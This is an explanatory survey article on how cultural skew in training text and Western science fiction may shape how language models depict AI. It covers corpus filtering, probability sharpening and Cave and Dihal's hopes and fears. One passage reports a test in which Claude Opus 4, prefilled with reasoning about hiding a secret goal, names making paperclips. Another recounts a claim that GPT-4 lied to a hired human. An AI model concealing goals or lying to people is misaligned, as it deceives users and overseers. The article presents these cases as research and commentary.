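# Cultural skew in training data and how language models depict AI by default

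## What cultural skew and default depictions mean

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, which they learn to do from very large collections of human writing. These collections contain far more text from some languages, countries and genres than from others, and they include many stories about intelligent machines, from *I, Robot* to *The Terminator*. Researchers in computing and the humanities have therefore asked how much this training text affects what a model writes about artificial intelligence (AI) when nobody has specified the names, places or endings.

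Beguš (2023), in *Experimental Narratives*, gave crowdworkers and two GPT models the same short opening: "A human created an artificial human." In the next sentence the maker falls in love with the creation, and the instruction reads "Please continue the story." Whoever continues it has to choose the characters' names and perhaps their sex, the country and century, and the maker's reason for building a person. They also have to decide whether the artificial human returns the love, puts up with it, or leaves. Beguš kept the wording vague to avoid steering the narrative.

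### From training text to default output

A model's training corpus is the text it learns from. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to improve the prediction. The result, called a base model, can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a court judgment or an argument on a forum. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author who has to keep track of what each character wants.

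Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with a set manner and values. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and then use training methods that reward the answers raters prefer.

Default output is what a model tends to produce over many samples when the prompt does not specify the feature under study. A single story is weak evidence of it because the next one may differ. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) drew 20,000 stories from four models using five bare requests such as "Write a story", and found a lighthouse in 51.2 per cent of them. The definition applies to each feature separately. Under the prompt about the artificial human, the ending is default output, but the love affair is not, because the prompt dictates it.

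Base models and assistants can have quite different defaults. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They drew 16 continuations for each creative-writing prompt and estimated how many distinct stories these amounted to. The average was about 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished assistants. Although the assistants' stories were less varied, a judge model preferred them in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. Finding a habit in an assistant therefore doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

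### How a common pattern becomes more common

Suppose that a training corpus holds 100 stories about a person who builds an artificial human. In 60 of them the creation turns on its maker, and in 40 the two live on in peace. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives the violent ending a probability of 0.6. If the software then draws endings at random according to the probabilities, about 60 stories in 100 end in violence, just as in the corpus. If it always takes the likeliest ending, all 100 do. Between these extremes lies any process that sharpens the probabilities, which one can write as raising each of them to a power γ (gamma) and rescaling so that they again add up to one:

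share of violent endings = 0.6^γ / (0.6^γ + 0.4^γ)

The share stays at 60 per cent when γ = 1 and rises to 69 per cent when γ = 2, 77 per cent when γ = 3, and 90 per cent when γ is about 5.4.

Post-training can introduce such a power. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to human raters' preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same mark for correctness, they found that raters tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the base model's probability for the answer. Training then maximises this reward minus a penalty, of weight β, for drifting from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the optimum is the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β.

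Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If α is 0.57, a β of 0.57 would raise the invented 60 per cent to 69 per cent, and a β of about 0.13 would raise it to 90 per cent. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the estimates used average probabilities per piece of text, and whole stories may not behave the same way.

Research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, had already named this effect bias amplification. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use the term when a model makes certain predictions for some groups more often than the training statistics would suggest. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) attributes the effect partly to having to choose one top answer and partly to the learned probabilities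 themselves. Those probabilities exaggerated the bias by 3.2 per cent on average, less than the top answers did.

However, a model's defaults do not always reflect what is most common in its training data. The lighthouse stories were rare in all the training data that Hamilton and Mimno could inspect. Of the generated stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words (Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper, lighthouse and six others), but only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data did, which is under 4 per cent. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the outputs as in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in much of the other fiction in the data, but they leave the cause open.

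Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, reached a similar result by asking 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees and tools. In just 14 categories, the models' top answer was, of all the answers they gave, the word used most often in general text. Drawing answers in proportion to word frequency would have produced the top answer 12 per cent of the time on average, but the models gave it 63 per cent of the time.

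Still, a word's frequency across a whole corpus is a poor guide to its probability after a particular request, so counting violent robots in a corpus will not predict how often a model writes one. When Parikh had several base models rank the leading answers in each category, they already put the favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. This result is compatible with the sharpening account if "common" means common in the given context.

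### Skew as a difference from a reference

Cultural skew is the difference between the cultural make-up of a text collection, or of a set of outputs, and a stated reference distribution, such as the make-up of the world's population or of published fiction. If a country has 5 per cent of the world's people and publishes 50 per cent of the world's science fiction, a model that sets half of its AI stories there shows a skew of 45 percentage points against population and none against published fiction. Which reference to use depends on the purpose. Population suits someone who wants stories for readers everywhere, while published fiction suits someone checking whether the model distorts the genre.

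Parikh's comparison with people shows how much the measured skew depends on the choice of reference group. The human answers came from American undergraduates of around 2004. Asked to name a country, 66 per cent of them named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and otherwise named Japan, France, Canada and others. Compared with these students, the models lean heavily away from America, but this result reflects where the students lived as much as it reflects the models.

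Skew differs from inaccuracy because it concerns the proportions of a collection, not whether each item in it is true. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. In 137 of these, the models credited a script with a feature it lacks, and a supposed religious function was prominent among those features. These answers are inaccurate regardless of proportion. Made-up stories about an artificial human in Boston are not false, but a collection of ten thousand of them would be badly skewed relative to almost any reference.

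The errors about scripts also follow a stereotype, which is a fixed trait that people attach to a whole group. Here the stereotype is that non-Western writing is sacred. A set of stories could have no skew in its settings, with each country appearing in proportion to its share of the world's population, and still stereotype its characters by making every Japanese engineer lonely.

Low variety is harder to distinguish from skew, because the two often occur together. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a simple choice, this is the sum of the squared probabilities. The corpus with 60 violent and 40 peaceful endings has a collision probability of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Outputs with a 90 to 10 split have 0.82, so two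 of them coincide about 1.6 times as often. If the outputs instead had 40 violent endings and 60 peaceful ones, the collision probability would again be 0.52. Their variety would match the corpus exactly, but the share of violent endings would be 20 points too low.

Skobelev and colleagues also found that models' outputs can vary too much. On programming problems, the ratio of the models' collision probability to that of human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before further training, so some models produced repeated solutions less often than human programmers.

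Reducing repetition does not necessarily reduce cultural skew either. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in four languages and applied nearly the same measure to the characters' names. Under plain prompting, two characters picked at random shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time. A procedure that drafts several sets of names and screens out the overused ones reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But a thousand characters who all had different English names would score zero, so a low score does not rule out cultural skew.

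### Four links from corpus to story

The claim that the cultural origin of training text shapes how models depict AI joins four separate claims:

1. Web text over-represents some cultures.
2. The fiction about AI in that text frames the subject in particular ways.
3. Models learn those framings.
4. The framings appear in default outputs.

The framing of AI is often a binary opposition, a pair of terms defined against each other, such as master and servant or salvation and ruin. A story built on such a pair is about whether the machine will obey or rebel, or whether it will save humanity or destroy it. Such a story can't easily include a machine that is a tedious colleague or a member of the family.

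Each link can fail independently. A developer might reweight the corpus so that no culture is over-represented, or the AI stories in it might come from a different mix of cultures than the rest of the web text. The over-represented cultures might tell much the same stories about AI as other cultures, in which case the skew would have little effect on how a model depicts AI. A framing might appear too rarely for a model to learn it, or the model might associate it with one genre and produce it only when a user asks for a robot thriller.

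The model might instead learn a framing thoroughly but leave it out of its default output. Something like this seems to have happened with OLMo 3. Hamilton and Mimno found that fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons makes up much of the fiction in its post-training data, but the model writes about lighthouse keepers when asked for a story.

An assistant's stories about AI may follow a recognisably Western pattern for reasons that have little to do with the make-up of its pretraining text. Raters may have favoured that pattern during post-training, or an English prompt may have suggested an English-speaking setting. Finding both a skewed corpus and skewed stories therefore does not show that the corpus caused the skew in the stories.

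### The AI in the story and the AI that answers

When a user asks an assistant for a story about a ship's computer, both the computer and the assistant are depictions of AI. Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant is something like a character in a text the model generates, and that post-training selects and refines this character from the many the model learned to simulate in pretraining. The assistant character is the AI persona that a model plays when it answers a user. Its pretraining prior is the behaviour the model predicts for it from pretraining alone. Because the assistant character is an AI, Marks and colleagues expect this prior to draw on the AIs in the corpus, and they name HAL 9000 and the Terminator as bad role models.

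Marks and colleagues support this with a test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They asked the model what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock aim of machines in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, which points to pretraining text as the source. But because the opening words already implied that the assistant was hiding a goal, the test shows that the model can play the scheming AI of these stories, but not that it does so by default.

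The two kinds of depiction can diverge because developers work on the assistant character directly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, uses the term "character training" for post-training that builds traits, values and a manner into the model. A model trained this way can have a courteous assistant character and still write murderous robots into its fiction, so counting the robots doesn't measure how the assistant behaves. Separate experiments are needed to test whether stories about AI affect that behavior. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the question, called the worry "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is likely real.

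## Where the training text and its fiction come from

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from web pages. A crawler, a program that visits pages and follows their links, saves the text. Developers then sort the pages by language, remove those they consider low-quality, delete duplicates, and mix the rest with books, encyclopaedias and program code. Each step reduces the representation of some groups of writers more than that of others.

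### The web as crawlers find it

Much of the web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes free snapshots of the web and admits that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its crawler starts from a seed list of addresses and finds other pages mainly through links, so it misses what people write in messaging apps, behind logins, or on sites that hardly anyone links to. Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, reports that 67 volunteers have helped add more than 4,700 non-English addresses to the seed list. That is very few for the whole web, though each address can lead the crawler to many more pages.

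In the crawl of July 2026, English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of pages, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Turkish had 1.3 per cent, Persian 0.70 and Arabic 0.65. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares somewhat older page shares for eight languages with their shares of the world's speakers. The last column shows each language's page share divided by its speaker share.

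| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

In July 2026, English's share of pages exceeded its share of the world's speakers by about 22 percentage points, far more than for any other language here. But the ratio of page share to speaker share is higher for German and Japanese than for English. Arabic has about a sixth of the pages that its number of speakers would suggest.

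The size of the skew depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts each website once however many pages it has, put English at 49.5 per cent in mid-August 2026. Such counts do not measure each language's share of the words a model reads, because pages differ in length and developers choose how much of each language to use.

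The next step, language detection, is less reliable for small languages. Common Crawl's detector can identify 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that the published shares probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese. Developers can now measure how often a detector is wrong with Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text in 109 languages.

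### What the filters removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the classic audit of these steps. It examines the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an English collection made from the April 2019 crawl. C4's makers kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 0.99 probability of being English. They removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Of the 1.1 billion pages labelled English, 365 million remained, containing about a ninth of the original text.

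The word list had the most uneven effect. Using a statistical model of dialect trained on tweets, Dodge and colleagues estimated that it removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent for White-aligned English and 7.2 per cent for a remaining category. The finished corpus was 97.8 per cent White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of the deleted pages, less than a third fell into groups that were largely sexual in content. Much of the rest dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

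The list also removed long texts disproportionately, which matters for fiction. It deleted about 8 per cent of the pages that had passed the other filters but 21 per cent of their text, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A single listed word was enough to delete a page, and "sex" was on the list, so a novel posted as one page would probably have been deleted. In *AIwriting* (2023), by Rettberg, Memmott and colleagues, the digital culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg says that someone who wants a model to write literature may not want filters to remove all the flirtation, insults and threats.

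Dodge and colleagues also looked up where the pages were hosted, as a rough guide to where the writers lived. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 per cent were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. The Philippines had 0.1 per cent as many, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, or about 27 pages in the sample. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server in the United States.

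*AboutMe* (2024), a study by Lucy and colleagues, used web pages on which site owners say who they are and where they live to see whose pages the common filters for English corpora discard. Language detectors missed English text from some regions of the world, and some quality filters in practice selected pages by topic. A step meant only to separate English from other languages can therefore remove English text by writers outside the main English-speaking countries.

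Deleting duplicates at least partly offsets this, because it removes the most from texts that many sites repost, which tend to be the popular ones. But a popular novel also prompts reviews, quotation pages and study notes, and these stay in the data because each is a different text.

The last step is to mix the sources. Dodge and colleagues report that the mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was 60 per cent filtered Common Crawl, 22 per cent WebText2, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent English Wikipedia. WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users had voted up, so more than a fifth of the mixture reflects their tastes. The Common Crawl filter favoured pages that resembled hand-picked collections, so writers whose pages looked different lost the most text. Filtering and the removal of duplicates together cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 0.57.

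The leading developers do not publish the training data for their current models, so outsiders who audit open collections such as C4 cannot check how closely the unpublished data resembles them.

### What newer corpora changed

C4 is out of date because it was crawled in 2019 and developers have since built larger open collections in many languages. FineWeb, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, are among the most useful. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels text in both by culture, language and region, which allows a much more detailed audit than server locations did.

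An earlier version of that audit used only about a fiftieth of the English text and found several regions badly covered. These gaps closed when all the English text was included. The amount of text in the regions' other main languages stayed the same, because the earlier version had already used all of it. Those languages supply most of the text for Central America and Central Asia, but at most 5 per cent for the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa. A model trained on this corpus would therefore be trained on a fair amount of text about Oceania, nearly all of it in English. Some places still have very little text in their own language, such as Saint-Martin, for which the audit counted 562 documents in French.

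More text in a language does not necessarily mean more text that reflects its speakers' own views, because some of it comes from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles and found that these outlets supply 5.3 per cent of the Arabic pages in FineWeb-2 and 3.4 per cent of the Turkish ones. In several languages with little web text, the share is between 5 and 18 per cent. For Chinese it is only 0.2 per cent, because there is so much other Chinese text. Where a language has few novels or forums online, a government's account of the world can make up a good part of a model's training text in that language.

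### Which novels GPT models knew

Fiction enters a corpus through book collections and the web. Because outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's corpora, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested what its models had memorized. They drew 100 short passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction dating from 1749 to 2020. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names of any kind. They blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it.

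One passage comes from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. After heavy rain, a character whose name has been removed goes to the farm with his family, carrying seed yams, hoes and machetes. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". Nothing in the passage reveals the name, so a correct answer suggests that the model's training data included the passage or something close to it. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6 per cent of the time.

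GPT-4 named the character in 24.4 per cent of passages from novels published before 1923 and in 23.5 per cent of those from science fiction and fantasy. The next best category was horror, at 5.4 per cent. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored highest on science fiction and fantasy, at 10.8 per cent. Of the 20 copyrighted books on which GPT-4 scored highest, 12 were science fiction or fantasy, including *Dune*, *1984* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

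This is the best available evidence that GPT models absorbed an unusual amount of speculative fiction, but it is weak evidence of how much fiction about AI they absorbed. The category combines science fiction with fantasy, so *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings* contribute to its score. The category is also small, because the 99 genre novels were divided among five genres. *Frankenstein*, the best-known story of an artificial human, scored 65 per cent, but it was grouped with the older novels instead.

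The results don't show a simple Western bias either. English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain scored 2.0 per cent, far below the 23.5 per cent, but modern American fiction also scored low. Pulitzer Prize nominees scored 2.6 per cent, American bestsellers 3.3 and novels by Black authors 1.7. GPT-4 scored well on old classics and speculative fiction and poorly on nearly everything else, including most of the modern American novels.

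Chang and colleagues trace the pattern to popularity. They searched for ten-word strings from each book and compared the number of hits with GPT-4's score. The rank correlation between Google hits and score was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later books, where 1 would mean that both rankings were identical. Passages from copyrighted books turned up on the review site Goodreads and on study sites such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. Passages from a novel that teachers assign or fans quote therefore appear on the web even when its full text does not.

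The books the models had memorized also affected their guesses about other books. When GPT-4 got a name wrong, it was roughly four times as likely to offer a name typical of the books it had memorized best as one typical of those it had memorized least. This is a small, measured example of well-known fiction influencing a model's answers about unrelated stories, though it concerns only names. Chang and colleagues considered how it might affect plots or values a matter for speculation.

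Beguš used the same test on works about artificial humans, the subject of her story experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised *Frankenstein*, Shaw's *Pygmalion* and several nineteenth-century tales, including E. T. A. Hoffmann's *Der Sandmann*, both in German and in translation. They failed on some other literary works but recognised every film and television script she tried, from *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* to *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Two of the scripts were Korean, the 2006 film *I'm a Cyborg, But That's OK* and the 2018 television drama *Are You Human Too?*

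The Korean titles show that the models have learned such stories from outside Hollywood too. But every script passed the test, so it doesn't show whether the models have learned the Korean series as well as *The Terminator*, or whether they ever draw on it unprompted. Beguš suggests fan fiction forums and discussions of games and graphic novels as further sources, which the test did not cover.

### What a model gains from novels

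A model may memorize novels but learn little from them that it couldn't learn from other text. Roland and So (2026) tested this in *Generative AI & Fictionality* by training two versions of BERT, an early Google model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained one on two billion words of English Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. Both versions got the same amount of text, so any differences should come from the novels.

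On Wikipedia articles that were in neither version's training data, the version trained without novels correctly predicted 65 per cent of hidden words, and the version trained with them predicted 63 per cent. But novels improved predictions for a few dozen words. Many were pronouns such as "you", "she" and "him", and others included "know", "want", "eyes", "could" and "something". Predictions of personal names got worse. Roland and So conclude that the model learned from novels to keep track of who is who across a passage, which predicting pronouns requires.

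On unseen novels the gap was much larger, at 66 per cent against 54. The version trained on novels gained 1.03 bits per word, so on average it gave the hidden word about twice the probability. Roland and So then picked the passage from each of 50 writers where training on novels had helped most. All 50 passages contained several characters, and nearly all showed them at a turning point, reading each other's intentions from a look or a gesture. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and knows that he wants to argue.

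Both versions also wrote 50 sentences. The version without novels produced election dates, chart positions and notes on nesting birds. About half of the sentences from the version with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what someone thought or did.

The study is evidence that fiction supplies much of what a model needs to write a character who wants something, so it is plausible that a model's AI characters also draw partly on novels. However, BERT is an old model that can't hold a conversation, the writing samples were small, and Roland and So did not compare novels from different cultures. Their design could test whether a model would depict people or machines differently after training on Korean or Nigerian novels.

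### Why English is not the same as Western

The share of English in a corpus is a poor measure of how Western its outlook is, although many discussions infer one from the other. English, German, French and Spanish together make up 56.6 per cent of the Common Crawl pages in the table above, so counting English alone would miss a good deal of Western text. Some of the French and Spanish pages, however, come from Africa and Latin America.

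A great deal of English also comes from outside the West, but nobody knows exactly how much. Common Crawl's statistics by continent rely on the endings of web addresses, and an address ending in .com or .net could belong to someone in any country. An Indian blogger or a Nigerian novelist who uses an American platform may be classed as American in every count. As the passage about Okonkwo shows, a model can learn a Nigerian novel in English even when Nigerian web pages barely appear in the counts.

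Sources within one English corpus can also differ in the attitudes they express. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2 per cent of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A model trained on C4 showed a bias in the same direction as the whole corpus, although they did not establish that the difference in word counts caused it.

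Translation also obscures where text comes from. The website with the most text in C4 was Google's patent archive, and more than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Most of those were probably machine-translated, so a Japanese engineer's text can enter the corpus as English. Translated fiction can in principle have the same effect, but the translated works that GPT models recognised in Beguš's test were all by European writers (Hoffmann, Prosper Mérimée and Leopold von Sacher-Masoch). It is unclear how many novels from outside Europe reach the large corpora in English translation.

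Fan fiction is even harder to assign to a culture. Hamilton and Mimno found that a good part of the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data concerns Japanese media, but an English story about Japanese cartoon characters may come from a teenager in Ohio or Manila. The story's language, its author's home and the tradition it borrows from can belong to three different cultures, so auditors have to state which of the three they count.

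A developer's nationality does not reliably show where its training text comes from. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a corpus of English web text. Public data is mostly English. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, purely English collections make up 57.4 per cent of the volume and purely Chinese ones 1.0 per cent, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. A Chinese company can add private Chinese text and train its assistant to Chinese tastes, so its models may still differ from American ones, but one cannot assume that they learned from a separate body of writing.

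Language is an even weaker clue to where a text comes from when the text is synthetic, meaning written by a model. Dodge and colleagues expected synthetic text's share of the web to grow, and developers now also produce it deliberately for training. Suppose a developer asks an assistant trained mostly on English to write ten thousand stories in Swahili for a corpus. A count by language would then show an improvement, but if the assistant falls back on its usual plots, the stories could still be about a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

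## How Western science fiction and other traditions picture AI

Whether a surplus of Western text affects how models depict AI depends partly on whether Western writers picture AI differently from other writers. Critics who think they do often describe the difference in terms of oppositions, such as obedience and revolt. Their evidence comes mostly from close reading of novels, films and essays, and very little of it is quantitative.

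### Where the idea of binary opposition comes from

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure taught that words get their value from contrasts with other words, so "hot" would mean something else if there were no "cold". The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss applied this principle to stories. In *The Structural Study of Myth* (1955), he argued that the meaning of a myth lies in how its elements combine, not in any element alone.

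To find the combinations, Lévi-Strauss broke a myth into the shortest possible sentences, wrote each on a numbered card, and sorted the cards into columns of events with something in common. He sorted the Oedipus myth into four columns. In the first, people are closer to their relatives than they should be, as when Oedipus marries his mother. In the second, they value their relatives too little, as when he kills his father. The third contains the killing of monsters, and the fourth contains names that suggest trouble with walking, such as "Oedipus", usually translated as "swollen foot". Lévi-Strauss took the monsters for creatures of the earth and lameness for a mark of people who have grown out of it, so he read the third column as a denial that humans came from the earth and the fourth as an affirmation of it. He thought the parallel between the two oppositions helped the Greeks live with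 a contradiction between their belief that humanity sprang from the earth and their knowledge that every child has two parents.

He also thought that myths move from an opposition towards something that lies between its terms. Life and death have no middle term, so in his reading of Pueblo myths from the American Southwest, farming and war take their place. Hunting lies between these, because hunters provide food as farmers do and kill as warriors do. Plant-eating animals and predators then replace farming and hunting. Carrion-eaters such as ravens and coyotes lie between them, because they eat meat but don't kill it. He suggested that this is why ravens and coyotes so often play the trickster in North American myths, and why the trickster is so ambiguous.

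Lévi-Strauss believed that people everywhere divide and classify the world by the same logic, as Cameron (2023) explains in *Lévi-Strauss Identifies Common Structures in World Myths*. If he was right, the oppositions in American robot stories do not make those stories distinctively Western. Cultures could still differ in which oppositions they prefer and in whether their stories include a middle term, such as an employee, an apprentice or a child between master and servant.

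### Four hopes and four fears

The best-known list of oppositions in stories about AI comes from Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear:

- Immortality and inhumanity: AI could let people live much longer, but they might change themselves so much that they lose their identity.
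- Ease and obsolescence: AI could free people from work, but it might also make them redundant.
- Gratification and alienation: AI could satisfy people's desires, but they might come to prefer machines to each other.
- Dominance and uprising: AI could give its owners power over others, but it might turn against them.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain in *Scary Robots* (2019) that the hopes follow from one another. People first want to stay alive and healthy, then to be free of drudgery, then to fill their free time with pleasure, and finally to defend what they have.

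Cave and Dihal argue that each hope depends on people controlling the machines, and that the corresponding fear comes true when they lose that control. In a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Dihal explains that control is so easy to lose because a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil these hopes, and those qualities would also let it choose not to.

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots make people obsolete by doing everything for them. The humanoids arrive in an American town and offer to do everybody's work. Their one directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Because almost everything people do carries some risk, the humanoids gradually forbid most of it. When their inventor tries and fails to destroy them, they operate on his brain to make him happy. The main character, who used to sell robots, ends up sitting with folded hands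 because there is nothing left for him to do.

In this story, the fear comes true because the hope is fulfilled. The story also doesn't fit Dihal's explanation, since the humanoids never choose to disobey. They follow their directive exactly, and people lose control because nobody can withdraw it. A story can therefore be about losing control of machines without including a revolt.

Cave and colleagues say that the four pairs come from Anglophone Western portrayals of AI, and they call for research on other frameworks. The researcher Beth Singler, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, says that young white men write most AI narratives and are also their intended audience.

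A published reply, *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, reexamines the four pairs in terms of gender. In Lester del Rey's 1938 story, two men turn a household robot, Helen, into an ideal woman. She marries one of them and, when he dies, asks the other to destroy her. For the men, this is gratification without alienation. From Helen's perspective, it may seem closer to slavery, but the four pairs leave that out because they cover only human hopes and fears.

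### Whether audiences see the pairs

Cave and colleagues tested the scheme on the public by surveying 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents saw the eight scenarios in random order, with no indication of which belonged together. They used ten-point scales to rate how they felt about each scenario and how likely they thought it was. In the table, the three highest scores count as "excited" or "likely" and the three lowest as "concerned".

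| Scenario | Had heard of it (%) | Excited (%) | Concerned (%) | Thought it likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Inhumanity | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 |
| Ease | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 |
| Obsolescence | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 |
| Gratification | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 |
| Alienation | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 |
| Dominance | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 |
| Uprising | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 |

People had heard of each hope about as often as the fear paired with it, which Cave and colleagues see as some evidence for the pairs. But other pairings fit these figures just as well. Immortality (19 per cent) is closer to alienation (20) than to inhumanity (13), and gratification (16) is closer to inhumanity than to alienation. A better test would be whether the same people had heard of both a hope and its paired fear.

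The emotional responses are more persuasive. The gratification scenario described a perfect friend who is always ready to listen, yet nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. The concerned respondents seem to have seen a threat where the description mentioned none, though it is less clear that it was the threat the scheme pairs with gratification. The wording also made two of the fears harder to tell apart, because the obsolescence scenario mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

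### Breakthrough, chaos and rescue

*Crisis Trained* (Vadjina, 2026) describes a typical American plot in which a technological breakthrough has unintended consequences, chaos mounts, and ingenuity or sacrifice finally restores order. Technology both causes the disaster and helps to end it. *Terminator 2* (1991) follows this plot closely. A military computer network called Skynet is destined to start a nuclear war, and a reprogrammed killing machine sent back from the future helps destroy the research behind Skynet, then has itself destroyed.

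Vadjina also finds that Americans talk about AI in terms of utopia or apocalypse, as either humanity's great emancipator or its final adversary. He argues that both versions make progress look inevitable. In both, the technology alone determines the future, so engineers merely build what was coming anyway and citizens can only adapt.

The rescue plot and the opposition between utopia and apocalypse do not always appear together. *Terminator 2* ends with a rescue that restores an ordinary future, which is neither. *With Folded Hands* has the breakthrough and the loss of control but no rescue, and it ends in a world that the robots consider a utopia but readers see as a ruin.

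Vadjina's main thesis is that science fiction acts as an informal training layer for American AI. He supports it by interpreting films, policing software, war games and company rhetoric, but offers no measurements, such as a count of how many American stories follow the plot, a comparison with stories from elsewhere, or a sample of what models write. He also treats the influence of stories on engineers and on models together, although the two work differently. An engineer may remember a film from childhood, while a language model learns from text that someone put into its corpus. He also uses "American" loosely, since he discusses Arthur C. Clarke, who was British, among the genre's writers.

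Journalists have used similar framings since the first computers. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) quotes British newspapers of the 1940s on Alan Turing's work. The press found a pilot model of his ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Some papers expected thinking machines to make many workers redundant, and others imagined human extinction.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a human to solve a visual puzzle and lied to the person about being a robot. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter calls his version wildly misleading. A model trained on no science fiction could still learn the same framings from news reports like these.

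### Japan, China, India and Africa

The main starting point for comparison is *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Cave and Dihal. Its 25 chapters cover regions from Chile to Singapore and came out of a four-year project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The contributors also study how local stories have mixed with Hollywood's.

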